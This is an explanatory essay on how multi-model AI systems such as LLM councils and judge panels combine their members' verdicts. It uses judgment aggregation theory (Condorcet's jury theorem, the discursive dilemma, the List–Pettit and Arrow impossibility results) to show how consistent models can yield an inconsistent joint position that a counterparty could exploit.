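# Group agency, judgment aggregation and exploitable inconsistency in multi-model AI systems

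## What is a multi-model AI system, and what counts as its position?

A multi-model AI system sends the same question to several AI models, usually large language models from different companies, and gives its user one answer based on theirs. Companies and hobbyists build such systems for research questions, fact checking, code review and grading other models' work. From the outside, the system looks like a single respondent. It labels claims true or false and offers or rejects prices, so anyone dealing with it can reasonably ask whether its answers are consistent.

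The same question arises for human groups. Courts, committees and parliaments also combine several opinions into one decision, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that majority voting among sensible people can produce a combination of views that none of them would hold alone. *Social choice theory* studies such collective decisions, and a younger branch of it, *judgment aggregation*, deals with yes-or-no judgments on connected claims. Theorists developed most of this work with people in mind, but the formal results depend only on the members' answers, which language models can also give.

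We call an AI system *composite* if it combines the verdicts of several models and presents one position to the outside. The models are its *members*, and its *joint verdict* on a question is the answer it gives after combining theirs.

### Voting, averaging and chair models

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted a small program called llm-council on GitHub. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which the program sends a query to several models, has them review and rank one another's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. VentureBeat reported the details. The default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model answers alone, then assesses the other answers for accuracy and insight, with the models' names removed. The chair, a Gemini 3 model, writes the final reply using the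 query, all the answers and the rankings.

That workflow doesn't require the chair to follow the rankings. When Karpathy read book chapters with the program, the members repeatedly rated GPT-5.1 the most insightful and ranked Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. The chair's answer could reflect the members' view, or neither theirs nor Karpathy's, and the user would still get a single confident reply.

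Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, launched a similar commercial product, Model Council, on February 5, 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. In *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland writes that three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) receive every query at once and a fourth, the chair, writes a unified answer. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, the chair resolves conflicts where it can, and the reply shows where the members agreed and where they differed.

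Microsoft uses the same name, Model Council, for a different product, which keeps the full GPT and Claude reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Because it leaves readers to combine the reports and gives no joint verdict, it counts as two separate models rather than a composite system.

Most panels of models that grade other models have no chair and count votes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke the reference answers to 120 professional questions into 5,414 short claims. Three judge models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then decided by majority vote, one claim at a time, whether a product's response stated the claim. Any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78 to 89% of claims, so the outcome for a fair share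 of claims depended on which models were on the panel. No step in the scoring checked whether the verdicts on different claims were compatible. This probably matters little for grading, since the researchers treated compound and duplicate claims as defects to remove, but it matters more where claims depend on one another.

So there are three designs to keep apart:

- In a *voting* design, members answer yes or no, or rank some options, and a fixed rule counts the votes. The rule need not be a simple majority. Engelland mentions code-review tools that settle routine decisions by majority and demand unanimity for irreversible ones.
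- In an *averaging* design, each member gives a probability and the system takes the mean, perhaps giving some members more weight. Averaging is common in deep learning: according to *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025), it makes ensembles of neural networks more reliable and improves their estimates of uncertainty.
- In a *chair* design, a further model reads the members' answers and writes the joint verdict itself.

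Voting and averaging can give different results for the same members. Suppose two members each give a claim a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.10. If each votes for the side it rates more likely, the claim passes two to one. But the average is 0.40, so a system that averages will reject it.

A chair also differs from a vote in that it can write an answer no member proposed, which may be better or worse than the members' own. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, separates procedures that always select some member's answer from procedures that fuse several answers into a new one. A majority vote selects, so it cannot be right when every member is wrong. Chen also counts *routers*, which send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it, as multi-model systems. A router combines nothing on any single question, but over a series of questions its answers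 come from different models while outsiders see one respondent, so the problem of fitting answers together arises for routers too.

### Why builders combine models

The usual justification is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a version with two assumptions. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. Independence means that one voter being right does not change the probability that another is. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows through odd sizes, and it approaches certainty.

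Three members show how it works. Let each be right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441

Together that makes 0.784, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With five members the figure is 83.7%. It rises because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big panel settles near 70%, which is safely more than half. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure because the share of correct votes then settles near 40%.

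Builders of AI systems cite the theorem directly. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a majority vote of three classifiers labelled speakers in recordings of city council meetings with 87.7% accuracy, better than any of the three alone. All three ran on the same underlying model, which breaks the independence assumption, as the paper notes. Combining them still helped because 24 to 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice, for both people and machines. Voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence, and language models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In the extreme case, where three members are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right only 70% of the time.

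Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. How much of a discount to demand from a supplier may not be such a question. The theorem also deals with one question at a time, so a builder can use it to argue that each joint verdict is likely to be true, but not that the verdicts on several linked questions are compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the essay that contains the theorem also contains Condorcet's discovery of a similar problem, that majority preferences can run in a circle.

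### Propositions, profiles and rules

To say exactly when verdicts are compatible takes a few definitions. The philosopher Christian List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives the standard ones, and a small case will do to illustrate them. A company uses a composite system with three members to buy a second-hand delivery van. The system has to take a view on these claims:

- The van needs a new battery.
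- If the van needs a new battery, it is worth less than €20,000.
- The van is worth less than €20,000.

Each of these is a *proposition*, a claim that can be true or false. The propositions on which the system takes a position, each together with its negation, make up the *issue set*. (The technical literature calls this the agenda, which invites confusion with the order in which a meeting takes its votes.)

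A set of judgments is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. Consistency is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, since a member can be wrong about everything to do with the van and still be consistent. A member is inconsistent if it accepts that the van needs a battery, accepts that a van needing a battery is worth less than €20,000, and denies that this van is worth less than €20,000. Any two of those judgments are compatible, so an auditor who compared the answers only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

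A set of judgments is *complete* if it accepts either the proposition or its negation on every issue. A member that declines to value the van has an incomplete set, though that set may well be consistent. Three propositions allow eight complete sets. Logicians usually count the conditional as false only when the van needs a battery and is worth €20,000 or more. On that reading, four of the eight sets are consistent.

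A *profile* is the list of all members' judgments on one occasion. (In llm-council, where members rank answers, it would be a list of rankings.) If each of the three members picks one of the four consistent and complete sets, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns a profile into a joint verdict. Examples are majority voting and what List calls a dictatorship, in which the system always repeats one particular member's answer. Even when three members vote yes or no on a single proposition, there are eight possible profiles and 256 possible rules, because a rule can assign either yes or no to each profile. A chair model also turns profiles into verdicts, but it is only loosely an aggregation rule, since it may treat the same profile differently at different times.

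### The external position and the opponent

The *external position* of a composite system is the set of all joint verdicts, offers and refusals that outsiders can see and hold the system to. For the van-buying system, that means everything it has told the seller, the mechanic and the insurer. The members' own judgments are internal, so a seller cannot hold the system to a price just because one of its three members thought it fair.

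Some systems, such as Perplexity's, nevertheless show outsiders how their members divided, and divisions are common even in excellent panels. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see a split with at least two votes on each side. With twenty independent members, each right 90% of the time, this happens in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is right in more than 99.999%. A split therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, but a close one does lower the probability that the majority is right. For fourteen members who are each right 70% of the time, that probability is 0.938 before the votes are seen and 0.845 after an eight-to-six split. Ordinary users can take this as a reason for caution, but a close split also shows someone with opposed interests which joint verdicts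 could easily have gone the other way.

An *opponent* here is a bargaining partner, a trader or a rival who stands to gain if the system's position is inconsistent, and who can choose which questions to ask and in what order. The opponent need not break into the system or tamper with any member, and may know nothing about how it combines their answers. The seller of the van can ask only for a valuation, while a mechanic with batteries to sell can ask only about the battery. If the system's position is inconsistent in the way described above, each gets the answer that suits them. The company then pays €20,000 or more for a van that is worth less according to its own system's other answers.

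### Where an inconsistency comes from

When a composite system contradicts itself, there are two quite different explanations, and the joint verdicts alone do not reveal which is right.

A member may have been inconsistent to begin with. Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Builders use this variation by sampling one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer, a technique called *self-consistency*, though it has nothing to do with logical consistency. A single model can also accept two claims and deny what follows from them. If the rule gives that member enough influence, its inconsistency carries over into the joint verdict. Voting may also remove the inconsistency. If the van-buying system has one inconsistent member and two consistent ones that agree on everything, the majority follows the two.

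The other possibility is that every member was consistent and combining their judgments produced the contradiction. List shows that majority voting can do this whenever the issue set contains three or more judgments that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is removed. The claims about the van meet that condition.

To tell whether an inconsistency comes from a member or from the way the answers are combined, a tester needs the profile, which is the full set of members' individual answers. The tester has to put the whole issue set to each member separately and check each member's answers for consistency before looking at the joint verdicts. If every member's answers are consistent but the joint verdicts are not, the fault lies in how the answers were combined. Chair designs complicate the test because the chair is also a model and can contradict itself from one reply to the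 next, even when the members' answers would have combined consistently.

A builder can retrain or replace a member that contradicts itself. But if the inconsistency comes from how the members' answers are combined, making each member more consistent won't help, because they were all consistent already. It would help if the members agreed more often, but the builder chose different models so that they would not all give the same answers.

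## How can consistent models give an inconsistent joint verdict?

Suppose a company is in dispute with a supplier over a warehouse that both of them use. The supplier offers a settlement under which it would keep the warehouse, and the company asks a composite system with three members whether to take it. The system has to take a position on three propositions:

- p: the other side has complied with the interim agreement.
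- q: we can do without the disputed resource (the warehouse).
- r: we should accept the deal.

All three members agree that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. They disagree about the facts, and the system takes a majority vote on each proposition.

| | p: complied | q: can do without | r: accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
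| Joint verdict | yes | yes | no |

Each model's row is consistent. B believes the other side has complied but thinks the company needs the warehouse, so B rejects the deal. C thinks the company could spare the warehouse but doesn't believe the other side has complied, so C rejects it too. The bottom row is inconsistent because, according to the joint verdicts, both conditions for accepting the deal hold, yet the company should turn it down.

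The votes on r come out this way because B and C have different objections. When the models vote on the conditions one at a time, each objection loses two to one, because only C votes against compliance and only B votes that the warehouse is essential. When they vote on the deal, B and C both vote against it and outnumber A. A and B form the majority for p, A and C form the majority for q, and only A belongs to both.

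List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a worse case, with three conditions, in which every member rejects the conclusion. If a fair price is added as the third condition and each model rejects a different one of the three, each condition still passes two to one, but every model rejects the deal. So a builder can't avoid the problem by having the system act only when its members are unanimous about what to do.

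### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

The settlement has the same structure as a court case. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) had criticized theories of how appeal courts decide for ignoring that several judges decide together. Their later article, *The One and the Many* (1993), focuses on a problem that can arise when they do. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and the law makes the defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds that both conditions hold, another finds only that the contract was valid, and the third finds only that the defendant broke it. The plaintiff wins if the court votes on each issue and then applies the law, but the defendant wins if the court votes on the case as a whole.

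Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*. They were troubled that the outcome of a case could depend on a choice of voting method that nobody had thought about. They did not think either method was always better, and proposed that the judges discuss the choice and take a "metavote" on it.

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Philip Pettit (2001) argued that the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, not only in courts. His example is an employee-owned firm whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do so if the danger is serious and the equipment effective, and their votes can split just as the judges' did. Pettit therefore replaced "doctrinal" with "discursive". He also preferred "dilemma" to "paradox", because the group faces a choice between two unattractive options rather than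 a paradox in the strict sense. It can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, argues that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems, though most later writers treat them as one. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods. It needs a distinction between the issues and the case, and it takes the legal rule connecting them as given. In the discursive dilemma, the contradiction is within a single set of judgments. List and Pettit add the legal rule to the propositions the judges vote on, and find that the accepted propositions can't all be true. Their version doesn't need to separate premises from conclusions.

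Mongin grants that the second formulation led to a successful mathematical theory, but thinks it leaves out something about how courts work. Judges don't normally vote on the law of contract along with the facts. The law may be less a proposition, which is true or false, than a rule the court has to follow.

This distinction is also useful for AI systems. A system that polls its members only on r avoids the discursive dilemma, because its external position contains no contradiction. It is still exposed to the doctrinal paradox, because its answer would have been yes if its builder had chosen to poll the members on p and q, and its users will probably never know this. The members may also disagree about the link between the propositions if they judge it for themselves rather than receive it as an instruction from the builder.

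Mongin also suggests reading the court example as one in which the three judges sat separately and a fourth judge later has to make sense of their decisions. The fourth judge must decide whether to follow their rulings on the cases or their findings on the issues. A chair model that reads three finished answers is in much the same position, and it can't tell from the answers alone which to follow.

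### When is majority voting safe?

Whether this can happen depends on the issue set. As with the van, the problem comes from a set of judgments that is inconsistent as a whole but consistent once any one of them is removed. Logicians call such a set *minimally inconsistent*. Majority voting among an odd number of consistent and complete members guarantees consistent joint verdicts if, and only if, every minimally inconsistent subset of the issue set contains at most two propositions. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives a short proof of this result and credits it to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe. Two is the lowest possible limit, as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out, because any proposition and its negation form an inconsistent pair.

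In the settlement, the troublesome set is {p, q, not r}. Given the agreed link, the three can't all be true. But any two of them can:

- p and q, without "not r", is A's view.
- p and "not r", without q, is B's view.
- q and "not r", without p, is C's view.

The set is minimally inconsistent and has three propositions, so the issue set fails the test. If the system also votes on the link, the set grows to four propositions and the issue set still fails. Each model votes for a different two of the original three, so each proposition gets two of the three votes, even though the three cannot all be true.

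If every model on a panel is consistent, majority voting cannot accept two incompatible propositions. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, and that member would have to accept both propositions. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so the panel can accept three propositions that cannot all be true, even though no member accepts all three.

The proof in the other direction works for any larger set and any odd panel. Pick two propositions from the set. Suppose just under half the members accept everything in the set except the first, equally many accept everything except the second, and the one remaining member accepts only those two. Each member is consistent, but every proposition in the set gets a majority. If the two propositions are p and q and the remaining member is A, this gives the table above.

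Some useful issue sets do pass. Suppose the system decides only whether the warehouse is worth at least €1 million, at least €2 million and at least €3 million. Its answers are inconsistent only if they affirm a higher threshold and deny a lower one, which takes just two propositions. If the members value the warehouse at €1.2, €1.8 and €2.5 million, the majority verdict is that it is worth at least €1 million but not €2 million, which agrees with the middle valuation of €1.8 million.

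A group can also reach an inconsistent verdict when none of its judgments is a reason for another. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) describes voters deciding on three projects with money for only two. If three voters each approve a different pair, every project gets two votes and the group approves all three. Majority voting can fail this way whenever a constraint, such as this budget, rules out a combination of three judgments without ruling out any two of them.

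The test assumes an odd panel. With an even panel, the verdict can depend on how the system treats ties. If two members blame the supplier alone for a delay and two blame the haulage firm alone, a system that counts ties as yes will accept both claims, which contradict each other, even though only two propositions are involved. Checking a large issue set is also hard. Endriss and colleagues show that the problem ranks above NP-complete problems in the standard hierarchy of difficulty, so a builder can check three propositions by hand but shouldn't expect a fast method that works for every set of three hundred.

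Failing the test means only that at least one profile produces a contradiction. The settlement, like the van purchase, allows 64 profiles, and only six of them (about 9%) produce a contradiction. In those six, one member accepts both conditions, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. According to List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the share rises towards 25% as the panel grows.

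Those figures treat every profile as equally likely, which is a poor description of members that are usually right. But List has a less comforting result for that case. Suppose p and q are both true, and each member independently accepts each of them with the same probability, somewhere between 0.5 and about 0.71. As the panel grows, the chance of a clash then approaches certainty. (The upper limit is the square root of one half. Above it, each member is more likely than not to accept both conditions, and so the deal.)

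If each member has a 0.6 probability of accepting p and the same probability of accepting q, the chance of a clash is 12% for three members, 35% for nine and about 96% for 101. Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately. A bigger panel is more likely to be right about p and about q. But each member has only a 36% chance of accepting both, so a bigger panel is also more likely to be wrong about r.

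Real panels should contradict themselves less often than this, because contradictions require members to disagree and models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, found correlated errors in a panel of nine. Still, the calculation is a reason not to expect that adding moderately accurate members will remove the contradictions.

### Voting only on the conclusion

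The obvious fix is to ask the members only about the deal. A vote on a single proposition can't contradict itself, and leaving out reasons can help members agree. In List's example, a legislature agrees to protect a natural habitat, though some members care about its beauty and others about tourism. If they had to agree on a reason, they might reject every one proposed.

For matters of taste, it seems right to follow the majority's choice even when it conflicts with the majority's views on the reasons. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Most of them think food quality should decide, and most think the rib restaurant has the better food, but two of the three want to go to the bistro, one of them because it is just around the corner. They should go to the bistro. It would be odd to tell the friend who wants the closer restaurant that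 her vote doesn't count because the others care more about the food.

The settlement is different because p and q are factual claims in which the other side has a stake. Suppose the system rejects the deal and the supplier asks why. The only two possible grounds are that the supplier hasn't complied and that the company needs the warehouse. Whichever one a chair model gives as the system's reason, two of the three members will have judged it false.

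The system could instead report that one member doubts compliance and another wants to keep the warehouse. Courts do something similar when judges publish separate opinions. But such a report describes the members' views and leaves open the system's own view on either question. Pettit argues that a group should answer for its reasons as a group, partly because it outlasts its individual members. His argument seems to apply at least as well to a system whose builder replaces the models every few months.

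Refusing to give reasons doesn't solve the problem for long either, because a group may later face a question linked to ones it has already decided. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Nobody has asked the party to justify anything, but its earlier announcements now limit what it can consistently say. It can give the answer they imply, or it can hold a new vote and may then have to retract one of them.

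A system with a narrow job can avoid the dilemma that Pettit calls "quite simply, unavoidable" for groups that pursue a purpose over time. If it only judges price thresholds, it will pass the two-proposition test however long it runs. A system that accepts any question has no such guarantee, because its issue set grows with each answer.

The company's system could easily get into this position without anyone trying to trap it. In March the accounts department asks whether the supplier has complied, because a payment depends on it, and the system votes yes. In April a logistics firm asks whether the company could manage without the warehouse, and the system votes yes again. In May it votes no on the settlement. If the supplier has seen the first two answers, it can hold the company to them without ever having asked for a reason.

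## Can any voting rule guarantee a consistent joint verdict?

A builder whose system contradicts itself under majority voting could try another rule, such as a higher threshold. But List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee consistent verdicts while keeping some basic features of majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of issues that contains two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negations of all three. The settlement with the supplier qualifies because r (accept the deal) holds exactly when p (the supplier has complied) and q (the company can do without the warehouse) both hold.

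The theorem asks for a rule that meets all of these conditions:

- *It accepts every profile of consistent and complete judgments.* The builder can't know in advance how the models will answer, and the system has to reply whatever they answer.
- *It treats members alike.* If two members swap all their answers, the joint verdicts stay the same. The builder may have no evidence that one model is better than the others, and won't want a single faulty model to carry extra weight.
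- *It treats propositions alike.* The verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and the same votes give the same verdict whichever proposition it is. The system can then answer one question without polling its members on every related one. It also makes no difference whether it asks if the supplier kept the agreement or if the supplier broke it.
- *Its joint verdicts are always complete and consistent.* Users then get an answer on every issue, and opponents get no contradiction to exploit.

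No voting rule meets all four conditions. List and Pettit concede that the condition on propositions is the most controversial, and most later work examines what happens when theorists weaken it.

### Where the contradiction arises

The proof needs only the profile for which majority voting gave an inconsistent verdict. Model A accepts p, q and r, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q, so p, q and "not r" get two votes each.

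If a rule treats members alike, its verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many votes the proposition has. If it also treats propositions alike, it must give the same verdict to propositions with the same number of votes. Since p, q and "not r" have the same number, the rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent, because p and q together imply r. If the rule accepts none, it must accept "not p", "not q" and r to be complete, which is also inconsistent.

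There are 256 ways to turn three members' yes-or-no votes into a verdict. Of these, 16 depend only on the number of yes votes, and only four of those 16 always accept exactly one of a proposition and its negation. All four, including majority voting and its reverse, produce a contradiction on this profile.

Larger odd panels fail in the same way. If two more models join, one that accepts p, q and r and one that rejects all three, then p, q and "not r" each gain one vote and still have equal support. Repeating this step extends the result to any larger odd panel. An even panel fails when half its members accept r and half reject it, because the rule must then accept both r and "not r", or neither.

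In a 2004 companion paper, List and Pettit draw on work by the mathematician Donald Saari to explain why such rules fail. Suppose that two models accept p and q but reject r, and a third rejects both p and q but accepts r. All three contradict themselves, yet the vote counts are the same as in the profile above. A rule that uses only the counts can't distinguish a panel of consistent models from one of inconsistent models. On one reading, which List and Pettit attribute to Saari, it is therefore no surprise that such a rule can't guarantee a consistent result.

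### When only a dictatorship is left

Giving some members more weight than others helps very little. List reports that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that the only rules meeting the other conditions are dictatorships, which always copy one member.

It helps more to let the rule treat some propositions differently from others, while still deciding each by the votes on it alone. Suppose the system answers yes to a question if every member does, and otherwise answers no. Any member that accepts r also accepts p and q, so the joint verdicts on the settlement are always complete and consistent, and no member has special weight. The drawback is a strong bias towards no. In the profile above, the system would answer that the supplier has not complied, although two of the three models answer that it has.

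The alternatives are no better for this issue set. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) describes all the consistent rules that decide each proposition separately. Apart from rules that always give the same verdict on some proposition, each rule relies on one fixed group of members and accepts a proposition only when all of them do. If the group has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship.

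Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman worked out when even these rules disappear. They considered rules that decide each proposition by the votes on it alone and that follow the members whenever they are unanimous. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives a proof of their result, which is that only dictatorships remain if, and only if, the issue set has both of these properties:

- Every proposition leads to every other through a chain of inferences, where each step may use further propositions from the set as extra premises. (The technical term is *totally blocked*.)
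- At least one of its minimally inconsistent subsets becomes consistent when an even number of the propositions in it are replaced by their negations.

The settlement lacks some of these chains. "Not p" implies "not r", and "not r" together with p implies "not q", but no chain leads from a no to a yes. This is why a rule biased towards no can work. Chains can also be missing because some propositions are unrelated to the rest. If the system also had to judge tomorrow's weather, a rule could let one model decide every proposition about the settlement and have all three vote on the weather.

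The result changes if the members also vote on the link, meaning whether r holds exactly when p and q both do. Suppose that each of the four propositions gets at least one no vote, which can happen if one model doubts the link. The system that says yes only when its members are unanimous will then deny all four. But if p, q and r are all false, the link is true, so the system has contradicted itself. With the link included, the issue set has both of Dokow and Holzman's properties, and only dictatorships are left. A builder who wants to keep other rules available therefore has a reason to give the members the link as an instruction.

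The property about even numbers is needed because of a rule based on odd and even counts. Suppose the issues are p, q and whether p and q have the same answer. If a panel with an odd number of members accepts each proposition exactly when an odd number of them do, its verdicts will always be consistent. With three models, a proposition passes with one vote or three but fails with two, so an extra vote in favour can defeat it. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe excluded such rules by requiring that added support never hurt a proposition. Under that requirement, chains between the propositions are enough to leave dictatorship as the only possible rule.

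If the rule must also treat all propositions alike, Nehring and Puppe's result covers every issue set on which majority voting can fail. Franz Dietrich and List proved a version without the requirement about added support. Their version requires the property about even numbers and allows one more kind of rule, which always gives the opposite of one member's answers.

The settlement also shows how these proofs work. A and B carry p, and A and C carry q. If the system accepts both, it has to accept r, which only A supports. So if the same groups can carry every proposition, A must be able to carry one alone. More generally, whenever two groups can each carry a proposition, the members they have in common can too. Any such group with two or more members can be split into two parts. Completeness requires that either the first part or everyone outside it can carry a proposition. If everyone outside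 it can, so can the second part, because those are the members they share with the original group. Either way, a smaller group can carry a proposition, and repeating the step eventually leaves one member, who is the dictator.

### Rankings as judgments

The best-known theorem about collective decisions concerns rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a dictatorship is the only such rule that accepts every combination of members' rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how the members rank those two.

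A ranking can be rewritten as a set of judgments. Suppose the company can settle (x), renegotiate (y) or go to court (z). A model that ranks the options in that order accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". The rule that a ranking can't run in a circle now determines which judgments are consistent with each other, as the agreed link did before.

| | x better than y | y better than z | x better than z |
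|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (x, y, z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B (z, x, y) | yes | no | no |
| Model C (y, z, x) | no | yes | no |
| Joint verdict | yes | yes | no |

The pattern of answers is the same as in the settlement. Majorities prefer settling to renegotiating, renegotiating to going to court, and going to court to settling. This is the cycle Condorcet discovered, and when these preferences are stated as judgments, they can't all be true.

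The ranking issue set has the chains that the settlement lacked. Three steps lead from "x is better than y" to its opposite, each combining the previous proposition with one extra premise. "x is better than y" and the premise "y is better than z" give "x is better than z". That conclusion and the premise "y is better than x" give "y is better than z", which with the premise "z is better than x" gives "y is better than x". The ranking issue set also has the property about even numbers, and Endriss explains that Arrow's theorem, at least for rankings without ties, can then be proved in the same way as Dokow and Holzman's.

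List and Pettit explain in their 2004 paper that their original theorem is distinct from Arrow's. It requires the rule to treat members equally, which is a stronger condition than Arrow's ban on a dictator, but unlike Arrow's theorem it doesn't require the rule to follow unanimous members. There is also no obvious way to turn judgments into rankings. A model's judgments on the settlement show which combination of answers it thinks correct, but not how it would rank the others. List and Pettit give an example in which the judges' majority verdicts on a contract case contradict each other, but their rankings of the possible combinations produce no majority cycle.

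### What it costs to give up a condition

Each condition in the theorem is also a possible way out, because a builder who gives it up can find a consistent rule.

**Restricting the profiles.** Majority voting gives consistent verdicts if the members are individually consistent and can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. Suppose three models differ only in how cautious they are. The most cautious rejects p, q and r, the middle one accepts only p, and the boldest accepts all three. The majority then always agrees with the middle model, and since that model is consistent, so are the joint verdicts. The profile that causes the trouble can't be lined up this way. C is alone on p, B on q and A on r, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

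List says that whether a given group is orderly enough is an empirical question, and suggests that discussion may make it so. A builder could let the models read one another's answers and revise their own. But the builder could then only expect, not guarantee, that the answers would be orderly enough, and models that have read the same discussion may start making the same mistakes.

**Dropping completeness.** The system can decline to answer when its members are too divided. For the settlement, requiring more than two thirds of the votes for any verdict is enough to keep the verdicts consistent. Endriss notes that a panel of 30 would need 21 votes, not 20. A panel of three would need unanimity, so in the problem profile the system would take no position on the supplier's compliance, the warehouse or the deal.

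A system that can decline to answer may also fail to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose that 12 of 30 models accept both p and q, nine accept only p and nine accept only q. Both p and q then pass with 21 votes, but r has 12 votes and "not r" has 18, so neither passes. The system has affirmed both conditions for the deal but reaches no verdict on the deal itself. This is consistent, though a supplier could fairly object that the conclusion follows from what the system has already accepted. If the builder requires the system to accept whatever follows from its verdicts, and still wants it to treat propositions alike, the system can take a position only when every member of a fixed group agrees. If it must also treat members alike, that group is the whole panel.

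**Dropping equal treatment of members.** The system can follow one consistent model. The others then become advisers at best, and the system loses the accuracy that comes from voting. List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which one member decides only when the votes conflict and the others can appeal. A chair model could fill this role. But the verdict on a proposition would then depend on votes about other propositions, so the builder would give up another condition too.

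**Dropping proposition-by-proposition voting.** The panel can vote on p and q and let those verdicts settle r. List considers this general approach the most compelling way out, since it keeps every member's vote equal and still gives an answer on every issue. But the system sometimes overrules the majority on a question, as it would here by accepting a deal that two of three models reject. It also can't answer a question about the deal without first polling its members on the conditions. Someone must decide which propositions come first, and people can reasonably disagree about the order. For example, a model that confidently judges the deal to be bad may treat that judgment as evidence against one of the conditions. Finally, List points out that members may gain by misreporting their judgments. B could defeat the deal by falsely reporting doubt about the supplier's compliance.

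Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that abandoning proposition-by-proposition voting doesn't always guarantee consistent verdicts. They draw on work on the lottery paradox, in which a person believes of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, but also believes that one ticket will win. Their impossibility theorem covers a wider class of rules, including rules that don't decide each proposition by its own votes, though it places different restrictions on the issue set and the profiles. It can't rule out every such rule, because voting on p and q and then deriving r gives consistent verdicts on the settlement. But a builder with a different issue set can't assume that considering all the votes together will be enough.

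### How likely is a contradiction?

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that the rule fails for some profile, but that profile might never come up. A carefully chosen rule might therefore decide each proposition separately and produce contradictions too rarely to matter.

Nehama tested this idea for two propositions and their conjunction, treating all consistent profiles as equally likely. He found that if a rule produces contradictions on a small enough share of profiles, it must be almost the same as one of the consistent rules described above. It either nearly always rejects one of the two propositions or nearly always does what some fixed group unanimously wants. So accepting a tiny risk of contradiction gains the builder almost nothing. However, that share must be very small, and the limit in his theorem shrinks with the square of the number of members. The result leaves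 open whether some quite different rule might fail on, say, one profile in a thousand.

List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) finds that, under majority voting, contradictions become almost certain as a panel of only moderately accurate members grows. It also identifies cases in which their probability approaches zero, but List concludes that contradictions are likely under plausible conditions. His earlier working paper, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001), suggests that they are more likely than majority preferences that form a cycle.

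In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) wanted a more realistic model than one that gives every member the same probabilities. In their model, an adversary chooses each member's probabilities from a permitted range, and the members' answers then vary independently. Their theorem covers any number of premises and any logical link between the premises and the conclusion. Whether the adversary tries to make contradictions as likely or as unlikely as possible, the probability of a contradiction can behave in only four ways as the panel grows. It can be zero, fall exponentially, fall in proportion to one over the square root of the panel's size, or never fall towards zero.

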